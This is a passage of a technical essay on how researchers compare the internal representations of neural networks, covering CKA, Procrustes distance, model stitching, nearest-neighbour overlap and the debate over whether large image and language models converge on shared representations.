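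Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from one network to another is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Some other measures violate this rule. Suppose three networks lie at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the distance between two networks is defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The first and second networks are then 0.13 apart, as are the second and third, but the first and third are 0.50 apart, almost twice the distance by way of the second. Such violations matter when sorting many networks into groups. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) reports them for about 10% of 100,000 pairs of networks in one dataset, using a similar conversion from similarity to distance. Using the angle itself as the distance solves the problem.

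Similarity measures that ignore rotations are too permissive for some purposes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure that pairs individual units, splitting a unit between several partners if the layers differ in size. Reordering the units doesn't change this distance, but mixing their activations usually does. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether two networks have similar individual units, which they can't do with distance correlation.

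### Predicting one network from another

Instead of rotating one network's activations, one can use them to predict the other's. For centred activations, the usual score is the share of the variation in $X$ that the best weighted sums of $Y$'s units explain:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

The matrix $B$ can stretch, mix or discard units. Researchers fit it on some inputs and test it on others, because with enough units it can fit almost anything.

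This measure depends on which network is used to predict the other. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit whose activations for red, yellow and blue are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the same as network A's first unit. Network A predicts this unit perfectly, but the unit explains only 73% of the variation in network A. Williams therefore warns against treating a model's success at predicting brain activity as a measure of how similar it is to the brain, since the model may contain everything needed to reconstruct the brain's responses along with much that the brain lacks.

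### Comparing neighbours

The simplest measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, one lists the $k$ other inputs whose activation vectors are closest to its own in each network, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by $k$. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. It depends only on which inputs are close together, so it can be perfect even if the two networks arrange distant points differently.

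### Joining two networks together

Stitching tests whether a network can use another network's activations. The computer scientists Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it further. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the early layers of one trained network and the late layers of another, and freeze their weights.
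2. Put a simple layer between them, usually one that can only form weighted sums.
3. Train only this stitching layer, so that the joined network does the task as well as possible.
4. Subtract the error of the network that supplied the late layers from the error of the joined network.

The stitching penalty is the increase in a network's error when another network's early layers replace its own. A penalty of 3 percentage points is easier to interpret than a CKA score of 0.8. The stitching layer has to be simple, or it might learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network and got a high penalty.

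They also imagine adding 1,000 units with random activations to a hidden layer. This would lower its CKA with the original layer, but a stitching layer could discard the extra units. Shea objects that distance correlation treats every distance as equally important. Stitching partly answers this objection, because differences that the later layers don't use have no effect on the penalty.

But two layers can be stitched together successfully without being alike. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could often join a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier point in another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer produced activations that differed from those the second network normally receives but led to similar answers. This is plausible, since a late layer has already mostly sorted the pictures.

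### What each measure leaves out

Most of the disagreements between the measures come from the changes that each one disregards.

| Measure | Changes to a layer that don't affect the score |
|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Rotation, reflection, shifting all the points together, scaling all axes equally |
| Linear CKA | The same |
| Canonical correlation | All of these, and stretching or mixing axes so long as no direction disappears |
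| SVCCA | The same as canonical correlation, if the 99% cut keeps the same directions |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection and shifting; equal scaling only in the version that uses angles |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, using Euclidean distance | Anything that leaves every point with the same nearest neighbours |
| Linear prediction | In the predicting layer, the same as canonical correlation; in the predicted layer, the same as linear CKA |
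| Stitching with a linear layer | In the early network's last layer, the same as canonical correlation, and adding units that the late network doesn't need |

Distance correlation and linear CKA have the same entry in this table, but they can give different scores. Colour networks A and C, which have the same three points with yellow and blue exchanged, show why. Their distance correlation is 0.5. Their centred inner products are below, multiplied by 900 to give whole numbers.

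| Colours | Network A | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Red with itself | 25 | 25 |
| Yellow with itself | 52 | 73 |
| Blue with itself | 73 | 52 |
| Red with yellow | −2 | −23 |
| Red with blue | −23 | −2 |
| Yellow with blue | −50 | −50 |

To calculate CKA, one multiplies the two numbers in each row and adds the products, which gives 13,401. The last three rows count twice because a square table has two entries for each pair of different colours. Comparing either network with itself in the same way gives 14,724, so CKA is 13,401/14,724, or about 0.91.

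Distance correlation is lower because it subtracts the average distance before comparing. All the distances in A and C are between 0.3 and 0.5, and the two lists are similar mainly because their values are near 0.4. Without subtracting the average, the same kind of calculation would give 0.98 instead of 0.5. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that CKA keeps all the centred inner products, whereas representational similarity analysis also removes the entries for each input with itself and the average of the rest.

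CKA's result isn't unreasonable for these networks. Reflecting C by exchanging its two axes puts its red point exactly on A's, and the other two points are then each 0.1 from their counterparts. Distance correlation is sensitive to the change in red's nearest neighbour, which is yellow in A and blue in C. The nearest neighbour of both yellow and blue is red in both networks, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 2/3.

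Two more networks show how much the scores can differ. Network D has A's points with red and blue exchanged, so the pair farthest apart in D is the closest pair in A. Network E is the earlier example whose distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95 are in the same order as A's. The Procrustes row shows the cosine of the remaining angle, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Score against network A | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
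| Distance correlation | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, as a cosine | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Canonical correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear prediction, without a held-out test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Canonical correlation and linear prediction can't distinguish these networks, because stretching and mixing the axes can turn any triangle into any other. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this problem arises more generally for layers with many units and few inputs.

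CKA gives C and E almost the same score, although E preserves the order of A's distances and C doesn't. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) separates differences in the order of distances from differences in their spacing. If two networks' distances differ in size but keep the same order, every point keeps its nearest neighbours, but CKA can fall. Two networks can therefore pass a neighbour-overlap test and fail a CKA test merely because their distances are spaced differently.

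### When CKA misleads

CKA can be high when two layers have nothing in common. If two layers each have $p$ units with independent, normally distributed random activations, their CKA over $n$ inputs is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 1,000 units and 100 inputs, that is about 0.91. In such a large space, random points are all about equally far apart and nearly at right angles to one another, so both layers' similarity tables have large entries for each input with itself and much smaller entries elsewhere. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this problem and a debiased version of CKA that corrects for it.

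CKA can also be low when two layers are nearly the same. Suppose a layer's activation vectors for 1,000 inputs spread evenly in ten directions. If we copy the layer and move one point in the copy further and further away, that point eventually accounts for almost all the variation in the copy. The copy's CKA with the original falls towards 0.003, although the other 999 points haven't moved. If the point lies well inside its category's region and moves away from the boundary, the network's answers also stay the same. Distance correlation falls in this case too, because the distances from the moved point to the other 999 become very long.

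According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Davari and colleagues exploited this kind of sensitivity by altering several layers of a network to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, while hardly changing what the network did.

Such tricks can also distort neighbour overlap. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shows that a single outlier can sometimes join the nearest-neighbour lists of nearly all the other points and displace their real neighbours. This can happen when researchers define nearest neighbours by inner products, because a very long vector has a large inner product with every vector that points even slightly the same way.

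Copying hidden units can also lower CKA. Suppose we copy network A's first hidden unit many times in one version and its second many times in another, without changing what either version computes. As the number of copies grows, the copied unit dominates each layer, and the CKA between the two versions falls towards the squared correlation between the original units, which is 0.25 here. If the units were uncorrelated, it would fall towards 0. *Contravariance Theory* proposes removing such redundancies before comparing networks.

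The name "CKA" also covers several different calculations. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) reports that these versions give different results on the same data, because researchers choose different ways of scoring pairs of inputs, correcting for bias and reporting the result. For example, some researchers report an angle, so the result for networks A and C would be about 24 degrees instead of 0.91.

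Another common choice replaces the inner product with a function that falls off quickly with distance, so nearby pairs count for more. In a study of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), ten pictures per category were enough for most versions of CKA to give stable scores, but the version that focused most on nearby pairs needed more. Its scores also depended more on which pictures the researchers used.

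### Similar arrangements from different features

None of these corrections helps if two systems really do have similar arrangements but produce them in different ways. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) constructs two such systems. Both receive objects described by two numbers. In the first system, the similarity between two objects depends on their distance in the input space. In the second, it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

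In one set of objects, birds and bicycles, distance and angle vary together. For example, a bird at (1, 3) and a bicycle at (3, 1) are 2.8 apart and at an angle of 53 degrees, so both systems treat them as different. The two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated for this set, which Dujmović and colleagues call the mimic effect.

They then gave the same systems a set of dogs and aeroplanes. A dog at (1, 1) and an aeroplane at (3, 3) are also 2.8 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so they are different in the first system and identical in the second. The correlation for this set was low, although neither system had changed. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of stimuli the modulation effect.

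They found the same effects with recordings from monkey and human brains. They also argue that misleading scores are likely in practice, because the pictures researchers commonly use fall into categories within categories. Two systems can both separate animals from objects, and dogs from birds, by responding to different features of the pictures. A high score would then be weak evidence that a network recognises objects the way a brain does, a conclusion some researchers had drawn.

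Dujmović and colleagues go further and deny that an arrangement of points is a system's representation at all. They say that most psychologists and neuroscientists think of representation as a relation between states of mind and things in the world. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, by contrast, had said that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation". This disagreement resembles the one between Churchland and his critics. The simulations count against the view that geometry is enough to define a representation, because they show that similar arrangements can arise from responses to different properties.

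### What defenders can say

One reply is that representational similarity analysis compares the geometry of representations, not how systems arrive at them. Dujmović and colleagues themselves note that many careful researchers use "similar representations" as shorthand for "similar representational geometries". On this reading, the high correlation for birds and bicycles isn't a mistake, because the two systems do arrange those objects similarly.

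Defenders can add that the arrangement matters for later processing. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, explain that the full table of distances, after allowing for noise, shows what information any weighted sum of the units could extract. A later layer, or another part of the brain, could use that information in the same way whichever features it came from. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) formalises this idea by proving that the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised layers sets upper and lower limits on how much the results of such weighted sums differ on average.

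This is a good defence of the measure, but it means we can't infer a similar mechanism from a similar arrangement. It also applies only to the stimuli in the experiment, and the results for birds and bicycles did not indicate what would happen with dogs and aeroplanes.

Newer statistics can help with that second problem. Researchers usually want to know whether one model would still match the brain better than another if they repeated the experiment with different people and stimuli. A bootstrap estimates this by repeatedly resampling the existing data with replacement. Schütt and colleagues found that resampling both people and stimuli exaggerates the uncertainty. If $v_p$, $v_s$ and $v_n$ are the parts of the variance due to people, stimuli and measurement noise, the bootstrap estimates the total variance as about $v_p+v_s+3v_n$, counting the noise three times.

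Drawing new samples of only the people gives about $v_p+v_n$, and drawing new samples of only the stimuli gives about $v_s+v_n$. The three estimates can therefore be combined so that the extra noise cancels:

$$2\left[(v_p+v_n)+(v_s+v_n)\right]-(v_p+v_s+3v_n)=v_p+v_s+v_n.$$

For instance, if the parts are 4, 9 and 2, the simple method gives 19, and the corrected one gives the right answer, 15. Schütt and colleagues fit models with adjustable settings on some people and stimuli and test them on others. They checked the methods on simulated data, where they knew which model was correct, and on brain recordings from mice and humans.

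If the stimuli are a fair sample of a wider population, these methods show how much a result is likely to depend on the particular stimuli used. They don't protect against a confound present throughout that population. If every available picture of a bird differs from every picture of a bicycle in both distance and angle, new samples will reproduce the mimic effect. To detect it, researchers need stimuli that separate the two explanations, as the dogs and aeroplanes did.

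### Choosing a measure

Many tests of the measures have used examples where researchers thought they knew the right answer, such as Kornblith and colleagues' matching layers. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) criticises this reliance on intuition and instead checks whether differences in the scores correlate with differences in what the networks can do. CKA and Procrustes distance both did better than a variant of SVCCA on tests with language models, and did about as well as each other on tests with image models. The 2023 survey covers several such studies and reports that no measure was consistently best.

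Williams recommends reporting several measures that capture different aspects of the networks, and warns against ranking models by a single score. Some measures are closely related. Representational similarity analysis and CKA, for example, become equivalent with an extra centring step. If we square the distances in A and C, subtract the average of each row and column from every entry, add back the overall average, and compare all entries of the two tables, the result is 0.91 again. Reporting both measures would then add no new information, whereas neighbour overlap or a stitching penalty could.

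For state-space semantics, the choice of measure also depends on the theory of content. On Churchland's theory, a measure that is unaffected by stretching misses part of the content. On Shea's, it may matter little whether two networks space their clusters alike. Stitching fits Shea's theory better than distance correlation does, though Hernandez and colleagues' results show that a later network can sometimes use very different activations.

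A joined network may give correct answers on ordinary pictures even if the two original networks are sensitive to different changes in a picture. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tries to improve stitching by also testing the joined network on artificial pictures that produce nearly the same activations as ordinary ones in the network that supplies the early layers. CKA scores on these pictures sometimes differed considerably from the stitching results.

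*Contravariance Theory* shows that a high linear CKA implies high similarity by a scaled version of Procrustes and by linear prediction with a penalty on large weights. A low CKA does not imply low similarity by those measures, since copying a few hidden units can produce it. A low score is therefore a reason to try another measure before concluding that two networks represent things differently. A high score still needs a check that there were enough inputs for the number of units.

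## Do large networks trained in different ways come to represent things alike?

Laakso and Cottrell's networks had at most ten hidden units, and all learned to name colours. Current language and image models have thousands of units in a layer and learn from different data for different purposes. The universality hypothesis is that they nevertheless learn similar features or representations.

Two networks can represent things alike in at least three senses. They might place the same inputs at the same relative distances, as Churchland's account of shared concepts requires. They might match only in which inputs are nearest to which. Or they might represent the same individual features, such as fur or the past tense, even if they weight them differently. There is some evidence for each claim, but evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

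### Matching one unit at a time

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked directly for shared features. They trained four image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and each named about 59% of the test pictures correctly. For each unit in one network, they then found the unit with the most highly correlated activations in the same layer of another network.

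The best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one. Some matches became much worse when each unit had to have its own partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces where another uses five. The two groups could carry the same information, although the sixth unit has no counterpart.

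In the essay "Zoom In" (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims about neural networks. One of them, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. One of their examples was units that respond to curves, which they had found in several image networks.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

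*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the models are supposedly recovering the world that casts them.

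The theoretical argument starts from an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption. In contrastive learning, a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. For the version that Huh and colleagues analyse, the ideal result is a space in which the inner product of two observations' vectors is

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+c,$$

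where $c$ is a constant. The fraction measures how much more likely one observation becomes when the other is nearby. If beaches appear in one observation in a thousand, but in one in ten of those near a seagull, the fraction is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. Since each event has one picture and one caption, counting pictures gives the same fractions as counting captions. An ideal image model and an ideal language model would therefore have the same inner products, apart from a constant, and so the same distances.

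Real pictures and captions don't correspond this neatly. No photograph shows that someone believes in free speech, and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. Huh and colleagues accept that such gaps could limit convergence. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that the fractions may differ between training sets. They also doubt that a space with a few thousand axes has room for the right values among billions of observations.

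Huh and colleagues give three reasons why real models might converge anyway. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. In one encouraging example, language models trained only on text arranged colours much as people perceive them, and so did a calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs.

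Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They treated each picture and its caption as the same input, which served the same purpose as Laakso and Cottrell's stimulus labels. They then measured nearest-neighbour overlap, or how many of a picture's ten nearest pictures in the image model matched its caption's ten nearest captions in the language model. Language models that predicted text better tended to overlap more with image models.

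The overlap reached only 0.16, however, which means that the models shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1, because each list contains ten of the other 1,023 items, so the agreement was about sixteen times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and complete overlap was noise or a real difference between the models.

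### Why larger models score higher by chance

Scores can rise without models becoming more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two other reasons why larger models score higher.

One is that larger models usually have wider layers, which can inflate CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average CKA of two layers after randomly re-pairing their inputs:

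$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{n-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of directions in which the layers' activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and 50 effective directions in each layer, the chance score is about 0.05. If one layer has 200 effective directions instead, the chance score is about 0.10. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance score is about 0.01 in both cases, because it depends only on the length of the neighbour lists and the number of inputs.

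The other reason is that larger models have more layers. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers, and each pair could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by finding out how high the score would be if the two models' representations had nothing to do with each other:

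1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest. Repeat this with, say, 200 different shuffles.
4. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled scores in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as a threshold. About 95% of the scores are at or below it.
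5. If the real score $T$ is above the threshold $\theta$, report $(T-\theta)/(1-\theta)$. Otherwise report 0.

Shuffling changes nothing within either model. The widths, the depths and all the distances stay the same, and only the link between pictures and captions disappears. A perfect score remains 1 after the correction. Some invented figures show how it can reverse a trend:

| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
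|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Threshold from shuffled captions | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Calibrated CKA | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Highest neighbour overlap | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Threshold from shuffled captions | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Calibrated neighbour overlap | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairings of an image model with a language model, using the same Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that focuses on the distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which items were close but not in how close they were.

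They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours. They say the trend in global scores largely disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 suggests that a weaker trend remains.

Comparisons with brains can have a similar problem. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, most of which used language models' activations to predict brain activity. Several found that larger models made better predictions. But when Lin and colleagues controlled for the number of dimensions, this advantage shrank or reversed.

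### Does the correction go too far?

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the calibration can remove a real trend. The layers with the most effective directions tend to set the threshold for the whole model, even when the highest real score comes from other layers. The effect differed across four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 image models.

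| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each come from only three model sizes, so they are weak evidence on their own. But when the researchers chose the middle or last layers in advance instead of searching for the highest score, calibration didn't reverse the CKA trend in any family. The overall geometry may therefore still be converging.

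The trend in neighbours is also a weak basis for a claim about all capable models, because it can depend heavily on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. With clipping, both CKA and neighbour overlap increased with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models (correlations of 0.70 and 0.84), but without it both decreased (correlations of −1.00 and −0.92).

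### The same neighbours at different distances

CKA depends on distances throughout the arrangement. Neighbour overlap differs in two ways, since it is local and ignores the distances themselves. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences.

For a global measure that ignores distances, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links between points that connects them all. The score is the proportion of links that two models have in common. Across the same 204 pairs of models, it closely tracked neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They concluded that global structure is converging too, as long as the comparison ignores distances.

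That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the models' minimum spanning trees, though global structures, agreed mostly on local links. A minimum spanning tree always links every point to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* found that such links made up about 88% of those the models shared.

You and colleagues' test of distances is more informative. They took the neighbours that two models shared and gave each one less weight the more the models disagreed about its distance:

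$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

The distances $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are first scaled to make the models comparable. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau=1$, 0.39 for $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau=0.01$. At these three settings, the average calibrated overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value. Stricter settings penalise every mismatch more, so some fall was inevitable. But the tendency for more capable models to agree more also weakened, which the formula alone doesn't guarantee.

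Churchland's 1998 account requires the distances between representations to match across models, so two models whose representations have the same neighbours at different distances would not have the same concepts.

### What happens with more pictures and newer models?

A picture's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models may list the same cars because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, an image model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model might pick captions about the same make of car.

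Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the lists grew with the collection, so that they always contained the nearest 1% of items, agreement between image and language models stayed about the same. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

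*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the fall to the stricter test, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when there are millions of points. In its own experiment, the typical overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs. The overlap hardly fell between small language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks with the same design and training data can therefore agree even on fine details, much as Laakso and Cottrell's networks with the same encoding agreed on colours.

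Better captions narrow the gap between images and text but don't close it. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write descriptions of up to 500 words, but the agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between image and language models was then only 51–58% as high as between two image models when measured by correlating all the distances, and 83–92% as high when measured by CKA, which a few directions can dominate.

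Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that the agreement with image models levelled off. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average would have.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the captions were partly responsible. They measured how strongly 21 language models' scores on a general-knowledge test correlated with the models' neighbour overlap with a recent image model. The correlation was 0.46 for the short, messy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions that people had written for another set of photographs. It was still 0.59 when the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clear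 information seems to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with overlap, which suggests that the trend depends more on knowledge of the visible world than on general ability.

The best image and language models in this study had an overlap of just above 0.3, about twice the figure from 2024. They agreed more than the picture and text halves of CLIP did, even though CLIP was trained specifically to match pictures with captions. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 directions accounted for most of the agreement between pictures and text, a small part of the language models' activation spaces, which had between 1,536 and 5,120 axes.

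### Translation without paired examples

All these comparisons require researchers to know which point in one model corresponds to which point in the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does without this information. It studies text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector so that a search system can find passages with similar meanings.

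They gave two such models different sets of a million passages, with no passage in both sets, and trained a translator called vec2vec on the resulting vectors. The translator converts a vector from either model into a common intermediate space and from there into the other model's space. Its training combines four requirements:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this difficult.
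- A vector that goes to the other space and back must end up close to where it started.
- A vector that enters the intermediate space and returns directly to its own space must also stay nearly the same.
- Similarities between vectors must survive translation.

Jha and colleagues then tested the translator on passages that both models had processed. They translated a passage's vector from one model's space to the other's and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors produced by the second model belonged to the same passage. For models built on different underlying networks, it did for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair. Standard methods for matching two sets of vectors did little better than chance on these pairs, even though they were given the candidate vectors.

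The results for three other models, all built on a language model called BERT, are less surprising. The nearest vector was almost always the right one even without translation. Their axes already corresponded well, probably because of their common origin.

Training the translators was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Translators trained on encyclopedia passages and questions generally worked well on tweets, but on hospital records, the translator for one pair of models found the right record 60% of the time and the translator for another pair only 1% of the time.

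Churchland hoped that two of his solids could be matched without labels. That can fail with three colours, but with a million passages the arrangement seems irregular enough for a computer to find the right fit. But Jha and colleagues used English passages from the same source for both models, so they didn't need the fit to show that the two models represented the same subject.

Successful translation does not show that the distances between vectors are the same in both models, because the translator can bend the space as well as rotate it. The vectors it produced were also usually close to the correct ones but not identical. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same kind of input and training objective, where agreement is easiest to explain.

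### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

Li and colleagues matched individual units, but a single unit often helps represent many things, as most of NETtalk's units did. Researchers now often look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to reproduce a model's activation vectors after passing them through a much larger hidden layer, in which only a few units can be active at once. The restriction makes each of these units more likely to respond to one recognisable thing.

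Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 24 models, including six language models. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. No more than 32 could be active for a caption in a text model, or 128 for a picture in an image model. For two models, let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be tables of how strongly each feature responds to each item, with a row for every item and a column for every feature. The score is

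$$\max_{\Pi}\frac{\langle Z_1,Z_2\Pi\rangle}{\lVert Z_1\rVert\,\lVert Z_2\rVert},$$

where $\Pi$ reorders the columns of the second table. In other words, a computer pairs the features one to one so that paired features respond to the same items as far as possible.

With thousands of features to choose from, the best pairing would look fairly good even for unrelated models. So Bangachev and colleagues shuffled the items in one table and found the best pairing again, as Gröger and colleagues had done with captions. The real scores were thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled ones. This makes chance an implausible explanation, but it doesn't show how many features have a good match. With this many items and features, the shuffled scores hardly vary, so even a modest similarity can be thousands of standard deviations above them.

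Nearest-neighbour overlap was also usually higher when they compared the sparse features instead of the original activations, especially between image and language models. They think this is because models share a set of attributes but combine them differently. Their formula for a model's representation of an object $X$ is

$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta.$$

$Z$ lists which attributes the object has and is the same for every model. $M$ gives the strength of each attribute, $A$ gives the direction that represents each attribute in the model's activation space, and $\eta$ is noise. $M$, $A$ and $\eta$ can differ between models. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each entry in $Z$ by the corresponding entry in $M$.

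Models with the same attributes can have different geometries. Suppose three models represent a lemon as yellow, sour and a fruit, a banana as yellow, sweet and a fruit, and a taxi as yellow, fast and a vehicle. The attributes' directions are at right angles, and there is no noise. The first model gives every attribute a strength of 1. The second raises "fruit" and "vehicle" to 3, and the third raises "sour" and "sweet" to 2.

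| Distance | Equal strengths | Kind of thing stronger | Taste stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon to banana | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Lemon to taxi | 2.00 | 4.47 | 2.65 |

In the first two models, the lemon's nearest neighbour is the banana, though the distances differ greatly. In the third, it is the taxi. So models with the same features can differ in geometry while agreeing on neighbours, or differ in both. Bangachev and colleagues prove that neighbours will largely agree if the strengths don't vary too much, the attributes' directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small.

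They found some support for the noise term in common English words. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about frequent words than about rare ones. The drop in agreement roughly followed one divided by the square root of a word's frequency, as errors from limited samples usually do.

The largest models studied had four billion parameters, whereas leading language models have more than a trillion. Sparse autoencoders also don't produce a unique list of features. A feature may therefore lack a match because one autoencoder split it in two or missed it, even if both models represent it.

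### What could researchers carry over?

If two models had the same geometry, a tool that used positions in one activation space could work in the other after a rotation and perhaps a change of scale. Jha and colleagues did something similar with a more flexible translator, which converted vectors from a model they treated as unknown into the space of a familiar one. They then used methods designed for the familiar model to find out what the original texts were about. They present this as a security risk because someone who stole a database of vectors could learn the contents of private emails. For interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, the result shows that some tools can be reused without training a new version for each model.

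Two models don't always need to represent things in exactly the same way to work together. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map connected an image model to a language model well enough for the pair to describe pictures and answer questions about them. As with stitching, though, this doesn't show that the two models arrange their inputs alike.

If two models agreed only about neighbours, researchers could carry over much less from one to the other. They could expect an example to have similar nearest neighbours in both, at least for broad categories, but they couldn't reuse a rule that depended on distance. In the invented example, a cut-off of 3 around the lemon includes the taxi in the first model and excludes it in the second, although the lemon has the same nearest neighbour in both.

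Matching features across models could save researchers from labelling every new model's features from scratch. If a feature in one model responds to the same inputs as a labelled feature in another, the label probably fits both. Li and colleagues found units with no good counterpart, so some features would still need separate study. Bangachev and colleagues paired features by the inputs that activate them, which doesn't show what later layers do with those features. A feature for sarcasm might make one model reply with a joke and another ignore the literal meaning of a sentence. The label would fit both, but an explanation of how the feature affects the first model's behaviour would be wrong for the second.
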